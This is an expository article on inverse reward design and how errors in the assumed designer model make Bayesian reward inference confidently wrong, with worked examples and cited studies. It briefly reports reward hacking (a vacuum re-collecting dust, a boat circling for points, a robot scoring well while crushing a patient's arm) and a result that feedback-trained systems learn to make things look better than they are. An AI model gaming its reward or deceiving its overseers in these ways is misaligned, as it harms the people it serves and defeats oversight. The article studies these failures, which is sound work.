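# Misspecified designer models and the limits of Bayesian reward inference

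## How a designed reward is used as evidence of what its designer wants

Inverse reward design (IRD) lets an artificial agent infer what its designer wants from the reward function the designer gave it. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what happens. In much of artificial intelligence, a person writes such a rule and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total.

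People are not very good at writing reward functions. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for the dust it picks up can earn a high reward by spitting the dust out and picking it up again. In one racing game, a boat circled in place collecting points instead of winning the race. In both cases the search found behavior that earned a high reward, but the reward function was wrong.

Under IRD, the agent treats the proxy reward, the function the designer wrote down, as evidence about its goal rather than as the definition of it. That goal is the true reward, the objective the designer has in mind, which the agent cannot observe. The agent assigns probabilities to candidates for the true reward and updates them with Bayes' rule. After it sees the proxy, each candidate's probability is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by how probable the proxy would be if that candidate were the true reward.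 These updated probabilities are called the posterior.

To infer the true reward from a proxy, the agent needs a model of how likely a designer with a given true reward is to write a given proxy. No model of a person is entirely right, and errors in this one carry over into the agent's conclusions. These errors therefore matter a great deal to whether the approach can work for capable machines.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the method for a small simulated robot in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Hadfield-Menell gives a reason to ask for a reward function even though the agent will second-guess it. Nobody can steer a seven-jointed robot arm by issuing motor commands, and an agent that looks for the goal behind each command will disregard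 a command that no goal could explain. A written reward function avoids this problem because the behaviour it picks out is always optimal for some goal.

### The robot and the lava

In the running example, a robot has to find its way to a target. Its designer, Alice, expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to tell them apart and writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. Then someone deploys the robot in a place with lava, which Alice never considered. Her perception system labels the lava more or less at random, so the reward for crossing it is arbitrary and the robot may drive into it.

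The simulated version, Lavaland, is a grid of cells on which the robot moves in four directions. A route's features, written φ, are the numbers of dirt, grass and lava cells it crosses and whether it reaches the target. A reward function gives each feature a weight, and the reward for a route is the sum of its features times their weights, written w·φ. Alice typed in the proxy weights, but her true weights, w*, exist only in her head.

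What connects the two is an assumption about Alice. She tried her reward out, in practice or in imagination, in some particular set of situations, the training environment, and she kept it because the robot behaved well there. So she is likely to have written a given proxy to the extent that the behaviour it produces *in the training environment* scores well on her true reward. As a formula:

P(proxy | w*) ∝ exp( β × E[w*·φ] )

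The expression E[w*·φ] is the average true reward the robot would collect in the training environment if it followed the proxy. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and exp is the exponential function, which makes good proxies much more probable than poor ones, by an amount that depends on β, the assumed skill of the designer. At β = 0, Alice is equally likely to pick any proxy. As β grows, she almost always writes the best one available.

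Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the posterior:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp( β × w·φ̃ ) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior probability the agent gave the weights w before it saw any proxy, and φ̃ stands for the average feature counts that Alice's proxy produces in the training environment. The normalising constant Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written.

Suppose the training map offers two routes to the target, a shortcut over two cells of grass and two of dirt, and a detour over six cells of dirt. Alice could have written a proxy that produces the shortcut or one that produces the detour, and she wrote the second. The agent considers four possible true rewards, which it holds equally probable before seeing the proxy. All four give −0.1 for a cell of dirt, but they differ on whether a cell of grass gives −1 or −0.1 and whether lava gives +5 or −5.

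| Candidate true reward | Value of detour | Value of shortcut | Chance Alice writes the detour proxy (β = 1) | Posterior (β = 1) | Posterior (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −1, lava +5 | −0.6 | −2.2 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Grass −1, lava −5 | −0.6 | −2.2 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Grass −0.1, lava +5 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Grass −0.1, lava −5 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

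The agent now has evidence that Alice minds grass, because an Alice who did not mind it would more often have written the other proxy. This evidence is stronger the more skilled the agent assumes she is. The agent has learned nothing about lava, because the training map has none. The lava weight is multiplied by zero on every route, so the two versions of each row are identical.

This is the central idea of IRD. Alice's proxy did contain a lava weight, if only by accident, and an agent that took the proxy literally would act on it. The IRD agent disregards that weight because any other value would have produced the same behaviour in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the broader principle that rewards leading to similar behaviour in training should count as equally likely. The formula satisfies this principle exactly for a feature that never occurs in training, but only roughly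 in other cases. For example, a true reward that penalised grass by 3 would also favour the detour, but Alice would then write the detour proxy with probability above 0.99 rather than 0.83, so the formula gives slightly more weight to the stronger dislike of grass.

Without the normalising constant Z(w), a candidate reward that gave every route a large bonus would seem to explain Alice's choice of proxy very well, because her proxy scores so highly under it. Dividing by Z(w) removes this advantage, because the alternative proxies get the bonus too. The likelihood then depends on how much better her proxy does than the others she might have written.

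Computing Z(w) is expensive. Each proxy in the sum requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do with it, and there may be infinitely many proxies. The 2017 paper tries two approximations. One adds up a finite random sample of proxies, together with the candidate reward itself. The other replaces the sum over proxies with an integral over all possible routes, raised to the power β:

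Z(w) = ( ∫ exp( w·φ(route) ) )^β

This turns the calculation into a form of inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique in which an agent watches a person act and infers what reward the person is pursuing. In its standard "maximum entropy" form, the probability of one demonstration with feature counts φ̃ is exp(w·φ̃) divided by that same integral. Multiplying the probabilities of β such demonstrations gives the approximate IRD formula. So the agent works out what the proxy would make it do in the training environment, then proceeds as if it had watched an expert do that β times. If the agent assumes the designer is twice as skilled, it counts twice as many identical demonstrations.

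### Planning for the worst case

A robot that knows the lava weight is uncertain may still drive through lava. Suppose the straight route in deployment crosses three cells of lava and one of dirt, while the detour crosses ten cells of dirt. In the table's posterior, lava is worth +5 or −5 with equal probability, so its average reward is zero, which is higher than dirt's. A robot that maximises average reward therefore takes the straight route.

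Hadfield-Menell conceded the point in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) and said that maximising the average would not differ much in practice from following the literal proxy. He argued that, as far as the robot can tell, the unknown terrain could be a magic carpet that carries it to the gold.

The 2017 paper therefore adds risk-averse planning. The agent draws a set of candidate weights from its posterior and picks the route that does best under whichever candidate is worst for it:

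chosen route = argmax over routes of ( min over sampled w of w·φ(route) )

In the small example, the straight route could be worth as little as −15.1 and the way round is worth −1, so the robot goes round. It would also have avoided the unfamiliar terrain if that had been a giant pot of gold, as the 2017 paper acknowledges. The aversion to lava therefore comes from the planner, and the inference contributes only uncertainty about lava's value. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell defended worst-case planning as a way to bring in a rough prior belief that failures can be catastrophic, without anyone having to specify which ones.

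Implementing this revealed a problem relevant to every later proposal for handling uncertainty about rewards. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which behaviour it favours, so the inference cannot determine that constant. But when an agent compares the worst cases of many sampled rewards, the arbitrary constants can outweigh the real differences. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely for this reason, and that he took a long time to find the cause.

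The solution is a reference point, an outcome to which every sampled reward assigns the same value. The choice of reference point also determines what the robot does when it is very unsure. If the reference is the starting state, a robot with no useful information stays where it is. If it is the average behaviour from the training environment, the robot tries to reproduce that behaviour. A third version scores each route against all the routes the map offers. The choice does not follow from the mathematics of the inference, so someone has to make it. In the extreme case, where one particular action is the zero point, the agent always chooses that action unless every sampled reward prefers another, so one dissenting sample in a thousand is enough to stop it from choosing anything else.

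### The 2017 experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated maps. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell for the IRD agent, with each of the two approximations of Z(w), and for a robot that planned on the proxy reward literally.

In the easy half of the experiment, the robot could identify terrain directly, with a feature for each type, including lava. One version tested for side effects, as in the story of Alice. The other tested for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward. In the reward hacking version, the robot had two sensors that gave matching readings for every cell in training. At test time, one sensor classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. Training gives no reason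 to prefer either sensor, so a cautious planner heads for the cell that both identify as the target.

In the harder half of the experiments, the robot had no feature indicating lava. Each cell produced a vector of 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain, and the robot saw only those numbers. The researchers set the intended proxy reward at +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. They conveyed it to the robot either by fitting a linear reward to the raw numbers from 1,000 samples of the three known terrains, or by training a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and attaching the reward to the labels.

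The IRD agent entered lava less often than the literal one in both easy versions. With raw observations the result was essentially the same, even though neither Alice nor the robot had any concept of lava. Lava produces different numbers from the familiar terrains, so rewards that penalise those numbers fit the evidence as well as rewards that don't. The agent plans for the worst case among these rewards, so it tends to avoid lava. With the classifier every method did much worse. The classifier sorts each lava cell into one of three wrong categories before any reward applies, and on a map with many lava cells there is a fair chance that it classifies at least one as the target. It also discards much of the evidence that the IRD agent needs to find the gaps in its knowledge.

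The results are published as a bar chart without printed values. The scale runs to 0.4 for the easy half and 0.8 for the hard half, so the failures in the hard half were not marginal.

The experiment shows less about inferring a designer's wishes than the method's name suggests. In the easy half, the researchers drew the proxy reward at random, so no designer, real or simulated, chose it to serve an objective. They measured only lava entry, so a robot that never moved would score perfectly. They had also picked their planning method beforehand by comparing variants on the same two kinds of easy map. Taking the worst case separately at each step was much more reliable than taking it once for the whole route, probably because a single sampled reward then need not be pessimistic about every terrain at once. Using the training behaviour as the reference point worked best, which the researchers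 attributed to the similarity between training and test maps. The experiment does show that, in a world small enough to solve exactly, a robot can recognise which parts of its reward function nobody had reason to get right and avoid the terrain they cover.

### Where the assumptions enter

The agent's conclusions depend on what it believes the training environment was. If Alice's test lawn had included a strip of lava and her proxy had sent the robot across it, the same formula would count this as evidence that she does not mind lava. An agent that wrongly believed this had happened would draw the same conclusion, even if Alice had simply not thought about lava. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell described two ways to understand the training environment. It can be the actual warehouse or simulator where engineers tuned the reward, which is a matter of record, or the designer's mental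 picture of where the robot will end up, which the agent also has to estimate. He also pointed out that designers choose their test situations partly to convey what they care about, and the model leaves this information out.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the formula to a designer who writes a separate proxy for each of several environments. It treats the proxies as independent given the true reward, so if a habit of the designer's distorted them all in the same way, the shared distortion would look like agreement among the proxies.

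The assumed skill β is a single number that someone has to set. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) warn in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that it may need tuning to the application, because the agent wastes evidence if β is too low and overfits if it is too high. In their experiments, simulated designers answered with a β of 0.5, and the agent assumed the same value. A real designer's β is not known in advance, and the 2017 paper notes that its error model leaves out systematic bias.

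The inference also depends on the proxies that Alice could have written but did not, which enter through Z(w). Alternatives matter for the same reason in conversation. When someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually infer that not all of them are, because the speaker could have said "all" just as easily. If the agent wrongly assumes that Alice could have written a certain proxy, it treats her not writing it as evidence of what she wants, even though she never had that option.

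Mindermann and colleagues let the agent choose which rewards the designer compares. In their example, Alice writes a reward for a flight-booking assistant and forgets to penalise overnight flights, because the nonstop flight she wanted happened to be a daytime one. Her finished reward doesn't show what she thinks of overnight flights, but her choice would if the assistant offered her only two rewards, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. In simulation, an agent that asked as few as five such small questions, even at random, did better in new environments than one that used ordinary IRD with the full range of 10,000 rewards. But no question of this kind helps with a feature missing from the training environment, such as lava.

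Alice also chose her proxy with some expectation of how the robot would respond to it. In the 2017 model, she expects a nearly optimal planner, one that takes better routes with exponentially greater probability. If she actually expected a clumsy one, she might have set the penalty for grass far higher than her true preferences justified, to keep the robot off the verge. An agent that did not know this would overestimate how much she wanted to avoid grass. Earlier work that the 2017 paper builds on had shown that when an agent's abilities are limited, the designer's best choice can be to give it a reward that differs from the real objective.

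The last component is the hypothesis space, the set of true rewards the agent considers. Bayes' rule shifts probability among these rewards but cannot add new ones. In Lavaland, the hypothesis space contains only weighted sums of the given features, which is enough when each terrain has its own feature. The 2017 paper points out that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would come close to what Alice wants.

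## Ways the assumed designer can differ from the real one

The IRD formula assumes a designer who has one true reward, tests her proxies in a known environment, chooses from a known list, and makes only random errors, with β setting how often. Researchers still model people this way. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same exponential rule to demonstrations, comparisons and presses of an off switch. Real designers differ from this model on each assumption. The formula doesn't represent these differences, so the agent can explain a surprising proxy only by revising its estimate of what the designer wants.

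### How skilled she is

If the agent sets β too high, it mistakes the designer's slips for preferences. Suppose again that the robot can take a shortcut over grass or a longer route on dirt, and that Alice doesn't care which surface it uses. The shortcut is slightly better for her, but she mistakenly writes the proxy that produces the detour. Before seeing the proxy, the agent gives equal probability to her minding grass and not minding it. Afterwards, the probability it gives to the truth, that she doesn't mind grass, is 35% if it assumes β = 1, 21% at β = 5 and under 2% at β = 20. Setting β too low does less damage, because the agent stays near its prior and only learns more slowly than it could.

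Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, proved that this asymmetry is general. If a person makes the best choice available, her true reward is among the best explanations of it at any β. If she makes a worse one, the probability the agent assigns to that choice under her true reward shrinks exponentially as β grows. They advise guessing a low β when in doubt.

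β is hard to measure because the formula uses it only multiplied by the reward weights, so a designer with strong preferences and little skill looks the same as one with mild preferences and a lot of skill. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating β takes a calibration reward, a known objective that researchers ask the person to pursue. Ghosal and colleagues did this with seven people in a small navigation game. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the controls were slippery. It made little difference for comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. The experiments did not include written reward functions. To calibrate a reward designer in the same way, researchers would give her someone else's objective and ask her to write a proxy for it.

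### Slips and habits

The formula treats two proxies as equally likely mistakes if they serve Alice equally badly, but real designers make some mistakes much more often than others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this bias out of their 2017 model and proposed studies with human designers to investigate it.

Proxies can share errors when a designer arrives at them by revising earlier attempts. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight publications whose authors described their process, and all eight had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) extends the IRD formula to a designer who revises her proxy as she meets new situations, but it treats each revision as independent of the ones before. A designer who edits her last attempt carries its mistakes forward. If Alice's detour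 proxy was a slip and she keeps it through three revisions tested on similar lawns, the agent counts the slip as four independent pieces of evidence that she minds grass. At β = 1, the probability it assigns to her minding grass rises from 65% after the first proxy to 92% after the fourth.

The best evidence about real designers comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, in which Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, to write a reward for a small grid game. The agent in the game should spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water sit in different corners. The designer sets four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards produced the right behaviour, but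 in opposite corners only 14 did. The main cause was that most participants (83%) ranked the four states by how good they seemed and gave the best state the highest number, without considering that the agent adds up its reward over time. Under one of the resulting rewards, the agent's best strategy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Participants also tuned their rewards to the learning algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with a standard algorithm. The study covered only one simple game in a one-hour session, but that game was far easier than most problems for which people write rewards.

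An IRD agent that worked out what the drinking reward produces would conclude that its designer wanted the robot to drink. Adjusting β doesn't remove the error, because β controls how strongly the agent believes its conclusion, not which kinds of mistake it treats as common. Ghosal and colleagues tested something close to this by simulating people with particular biases. Fitting β helped when the simulated people were short-sighted but made no difference when they were too optimistic about outcomes. An agent that knew the exact bias often did far better than one that had only fitted β.

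### Where she tried it out

A mistake about which situations the designer had in view can make the agent either careless or timid.

Suppose the agent wrongly believes that Alice's training map offered two routes to the target, one crossing three lava cells and one dirt cell, the other crossing ten dirt cells. Under her proxy, with its accidental lava weight, the lava route scores higher. The agent calculates that if lava were worth −5 to Alice, the chance of her writing such a proxy would be less than one in a million at β = 1, so it almost rules out that value. Risk-averse planning does not protect against this error, because the rewards it samples will almost certainly include none in which lava is bad.

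In the opposite case, Alice tested the robot on an unfamiliar surface, such as brick paving, and was happy to see it cross. If the robot has no record of that test, it treats the paving weight as an accident and goes around the paving every time. This usually does much less harm than driving into lava, but if the only route to the target crosses paving, the robot may never set off.

Designers don't keep a precise record of which situations they considered. He and Dragan describe an engineer whose development set might hold every situation in several million miles of driving data, of which she can look at only a fraction. An agent that took the whole dataset for the training environment would wrongly assume she had considered roads she never saw. The grid-game participants had a milder version of the same problem, since they knew the food and water could be in any corners and still wrote rewards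 that failed in some layouts.

### What else she could have written

The agent can also be wrong about which proxies the designer could write. Suppose Alice's software lets her reward only speed. Every proxy she can write sends the robot over the grass, so her choice is no evidence of whether she minds that. If the agent thinks she could also have written the detour proxy, the probability it assigns to her minding grass falls from 50% to 23% at β = 1, and to below 0.1% at β = 5.

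Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, sorted mistakes about which options a person had into classes and measured the harm each class did. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheap bag concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. The classes depend on how the robot's list of options differs from the real one, and on whether the best option across both lists was open to the person.

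The experiment used four grid worlds containing lava, with demonstrated routes as the person's feedback. A simulated person picked the best route on her list. The robot inferred her reward once with her real list and once with a wrong one, then acted on each result. The researchers generated 24 cases per class. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong list, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

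| Class | The agent's list | Was the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options she lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options she lacked | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. Most of the loss came from B3, where the worst case lost 24.7. In one B3 example, the person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list included her route and several shorter, cleaner ones, but not the worse route she had rejected. Her route was the longest on that list and crossed the most lava, so the robot inferred that she liked both long trips and lava.

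Swapping the two lists turns any harmful A1 case into an equally helpful A2 case. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is zero if the lists are as likely to come up in one order as in the other and the person would make the same choice from both. Real agents' errors are probably less balanced. An agent can enumerate every reward function that the software accepts, which is far more than any designer considers, so I expect it to add options much more often than it leaves them out.

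Adding options to the robot's list did harm in a fifth grid world, where the researchers gave the person a realistic bias. She considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to hear "goal" as "end". The robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot interpreted her long route through lava as a rejection of that alternative, and lost 0.666 as a result.

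Researchers disagree about whether an agent should lean toward assuming that a person has too many options or too few. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list of options, which makes the mildly helpful case A2 more likely and the disastrous case B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend a short list. In their example, someone steering a robot arm by joystick wants to carry a cup of coffee upright, but her best attempt spills most of it. A robot that compares her attempt with every movement the arm could make concludes that she wants to spill coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that an agent that assumes too many options can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that assumes too few will at worst learn nothing. The proof assumes that the person always picks the best option she has.

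The disagreement depends on whether the person could have done what she wanted. If she could, extra options on the agent's list do little harm. If she couldn't, as with the coffee, the agent mistakes her limits for her preferences. Reward designers often can't, which favours the short list. Freedman and colleagues' averages also favour it. The average loss was 0.04 when the list left options out, and 0.228 when it added options and the best one was out of the person's reach, though results within each class varied by much more than that difference. Both teams studied demonstrations, so applying their findings to written rewards relies on analogy.

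### Whether she was teaching

A person can act simply to get a good result or to show the robot something. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call the first kind of person literal and the second pedagogic. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and tries to infer whether walking on grass is allowed. If it is, a literal walker is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic walker always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that starts with even odds and sees her take the pavement puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds if it assumes she is literal, and at one if it assumes she is pedagogic.

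So a robot that takes a literal person for a teacher infers too much, and one that takes a teacher for a literal person infers too little. Milli and Dragan proved that the second mistake is the safer one in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff:

teacher read as a teacher ≥ teacher read literally ≥ literal person read literally ≥ literal person read as a teacher

The proof has three steps. The robot's best response to a teacher is, by definition, to read her as a teacher, so this does at least as well as reading her literally. A teacher adapts her behaviour to a robot that reads literally, so that robot does at least as well with her as with a literal person. The best response to a literal person is to read them literally, so reading them as a teacher can't do better.

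They then tried the robots on data from 60 people playing a grid game with safe and dangerous tiles. In half the conditions, people were asked only to score points. In the other half, they were told that a learner would watch their moves and that they would earn the learner's points as well. As the proof predicts, the worst pairing was a literal person interpreted as a teacher. But the literal robot also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people who set out to teach don't all do it the way the model assumes. Only 70% of them were described better by the teaching model than by the literal model. Simulating that mixture cut the teaching robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot, though this explained only part of the gap.

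Milli and Dragan blended the two models of the teachers. The blend predicted people's moves much more accurately, but it did not improve the robot's guesses about the reward. They also constructed a small case in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse at identifying the objective behind it.

IRD assumes the designer anticipated what the robot would do with each proxy. The participants who ranked states by how good they seemed had not done this. An agent that assumes they chose their numbers with the robot's behaviour in mind is making something like the riskier of the two mistakes Milli and Dragan describe.

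### What she knew and what she was planning

Choices depend on beliefs as well as wants, and the agent observes neither. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk. Similarly, if the agent assumes Alice knew how her perception system would label lava, it will treat her meaningless lava weight as a deliberate choice.

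Reward inference can also go wrong when the designer is following a long-term plan. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time, and a model that includes the goal but gets some details wrong may do worse. Similarly, a designer who rewards a legged robot for standing, intending to reward walking next month, could be misread as only wanting it to stand.

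False beliefs don't always prevent correct inference. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models a person who compares two stretches of behaviour by the reward along each plus her own estimate of how good its end point is. Under that model, an agent can recover the reward even from someone who is wrong about how the world works, and in simulation it recovered the same reward from two people with different beliefs. But this requires many such comparisons, and a single proxy reward doesn't provide comparable evidence.

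The designer's observations matter as much as her beliefs. She keeps a proxy because the robot's behaviour looked good to her, but the IRD formula treats the behaviour as though it was good. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses the same gap in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. When people see only part of what happens, the training favours whatever looks best to them. The paper proves that the resulting system will make things look better than they are, do worse at the actual task to make a good impression, or both.

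As of late 2026, the designer is often a language model. It writes a batch of reward functions as code, a training run tests each one, and the model revises the best one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods on simulated robots, including some that use a second model to judge success from video frames. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained robots and rated whether each had done its task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark score for simple arm movements (0.78) but poorly for robots assisting a patient (0.36) and for humanoid robots (0.26). One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Such force is hard to see on video, so the designer may miss it. An agent that treated the final reward function as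 evidence of what its designer had accepted would still infer that the designer approved of the force.

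## Why the agent becomes confident in the wrong reward

Bayes' rule can only shift probability among the hypotheses the agent starts with. When evidence makes one of them less probable, the others together become more probable, even if they also explain the evidence badly. An agent whose hypotheses are all false can therefore become almost certain of one of them.

The agent can become confident in the wrong reward even when the true reward is on its list. The agent has to combine a candidate reward with its designer model to predict which proxies the designer will write. If that model is wrong, every candidate, including the true reward, leads to false predictions. This fits the definition of misspecification in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), which is that no setting of the model's parameters matches the process that produced the data.

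### Where the posterior ends up

When every hypothesis is false, the posterior usually concentrates on the one whose predictions come closest to reality. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If outcome x really occurs with probability p(x), and a hypothesis gives it probability q(x), the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × log( p(x) / q(x) )

with the sum running over all possible outcomes. It is zero when the hypothesis predicts exactly the right frequencies, and it grows as the predictions get worse. For a fair coin, the hypothesis that heads comes up 42% of the time has a divergence of 0.013, and the hypothesis that it comes up 60% of the time has a divergence of 0.020.

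Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, so the logarithms of these ratios add up. On average, each toss moves the log odds toward the closer hypothesis by the difference between the two divergences, here about 0.007. After 10,000 tosses the total is about 74, or odds of roughly 10³² to one. The agent is then almost certain that the coin lands heads 42% of the time, although the coin is fair.

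Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that with enough data the posterior stays within a set of hypotheses. If the set contains more than one, the posterior need not converge. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that for models with smoothly adjustable parameters, the posterior approaches a bell curve around the closest parameter value, and the curve narrows as data accumulate.

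The width of that curve normally indicates how far off the estimate might be. If the model is right and there is plenty of data, a range holding 95% of the posterior contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that this guarantee fails when the model is wrong. In their example, the model assumes measurements scatter around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 3, the 95% range contains the true mean in only 49% of experiments. More data doesn't help, because the range and the typical error shrink at the same rate. If the real scatter is smaller than the model assumes, the range is too wide instead.

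In that example, the posterior is at least centred on the right value. When the closest hypothesis is wrong about the thing the agent cares about, more data makes the inference worse, because the posterior narrows around the wrong value until it excludes the right one. In IRD, the designer model is the likelihood, and Jewson points out that the effect of a wrong likelihood generally doesn't fade as data accumulate, while the influence of a poor prior does.

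### Overconfidence in biology and economics

Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees from DNA have long gotten results that look too certain. The first Bayesian calculation of this kind assigned a probability of 0.9999 to its preferred tree for five species of great apes, using only 739 DNA positions. Biologists have also obtained conflicting trees from the same data, each with an extremely high probability, by changing the assumed model of how DNA evolves.

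*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) explains much of this overconfidence with a coin example. Suppose the coin is fair, but the only two hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. They are equally wrong, so ideally the odds would stay near even. But each head in excess of the number of tails multiplies the odds for the 60% hypothesis by 1.5. After 510 heads and 490 tails, the excess is 20 and the 60% hypothesis has a probability of 0.9997. A coin that landed heads 60% of the time would produce so few heads less than once in ten million runs of 1,000 tosses. The posterior doesn't reflect this, because it only compares the two hypotheses with each other.

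With 1,000 tosses, one of the two hypotheses ends up with a posterior probability above 99% in 73% of datasets. With a million tosses, this happens in 99% of datasets, and which hypothesis it is depends on chance.

Making one hypothesis less wrong helps only slowly. Yang and Zhu replaced the 40% hypothesis with one of 42%, which is closer to the truth, yet after 1,000 tosses the worse hypothesis still had a probability above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. At that point the log odds favor the better hypothesis by about 7 on average, but chance typically moves them by 11 or 12 in either direction. This average advantage grows in proportion to the number of tosses and the effect of chance only with its square root, so the better hypothesis eventually wins. For every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611, however, the worse one had a probability above 99% in more than 1% of datasets. If both hypotheses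 err in the same direction, rather than in opposite directions as here, the better one wins without this problem.

The same thing happened when inferring evolutionary trees. Yang and Zhu simulated DNA that evolved at different rates in different positions, then analysed it with a model that assumed one rate. In 16.6% of datasets with 10,000 positions, the analysis assigned a wrong tree a probability above 99%.

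Economists and neuroscientists also encounter overconfident model probabilities. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) revisits a well-known comparison of nine models of the economy, in which one model had received a probability of 0.99. The paper repeats the comparison on 1,000 resampled datasets. In 35% of them, some model received a probability above 0.99, but five different models did so across those datasets.

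They also derived conditions that make this likely for linear regression models, and two of these apply closely to reward inference. One is that the competing models approximate reality in very different ways, as "lava is harmless" and "lava is terrible" do. The other is that the models underestimate how variable the data are, as an agent does when it sets β too high.

The posterior is correct given its assumptions, so one can argue that the fault lies with whoever left the truth out of the model. Yang and Zhu take this argument seriously, and note that statisticians can check separately whether a model fits the data at all. But biologists have refined their models of evolution for three decades and still get these results. Designer models are much cruder, and an agent with a single proxy has very little data for checking the fit.

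### How one proxy can all but rule out the truth

These results concern hundreds or thousands of observations, but a designer may write only one proxy. In reward inference, a high β can have much the same effect as a large dataset, because the approximation Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used treats one proxy as β demonstrations.

Suppose the agent starts with even odds between two hypotheses about Alice: that lava is harmless (A), or that lava is bad (B), which is the truth. Alice has written a proxy that ignores lava, though she could have written one that penalises it. Her training maps contained no lava, so the odds should stay even.

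But the agent wrongly believes that her maps did contain lava. It calculates that the two proxies would have earned these amounts of true reward in training:

| Hypothesis | Proxy that ignores lava | Proxy that penalises lava |
|---|---|---|
| A: lava is harmless | 5 | 4 |
| B: lava is bad | 2 | 5 |

At β = 1, the probability that Alice would write the proxy that ignores lava is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴) = 0.731 under A and e² / (e² + e⁵) = 0.047 under B. The prior is even, so the posterior probability of B is 0.047 / (0.731 + 0.047) = 0.061. Higher values of β give more extreme results:

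| β | Chance she ignores lava, under A | Chance she ignores lava, under B | Posterior probability of B | Chance that 100 samples include B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.047 | 0.061 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.00012 | 0.00013 | 1.3% |

The last column shows the effect on risk-averse planning, which avoids lava only if the sampled rewards include B. At β = 1, the agent already strongly favors the wrong reward, but 100 samples will almost always include B, so the robot still avoids the lava. At β = 3, they almost never include B, and the robot crosses the lava as it would without risk aversion. Drawing more samples would help, but at β = 3 the planner would need about 23,000 for a 95% chance of including B.

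Stronger preferences have the same effect as a higher β. If the rewards in the first of these tables were three times as large, β = 1 would give the results in the bottom row.

The agent has no sign that anything is wrong. At β = 3, the proxy that Alice wrote had a probability of 95% under hypothesis A, so a check for surprising evidence would find nothing. Freedman and colleagues point out that some modelling errors are easy to catch because the person does something the robot thought impossible, and the robot can then return to a safe default. Here, Alice did what the agent would expect of someone who doesn't mind lava.

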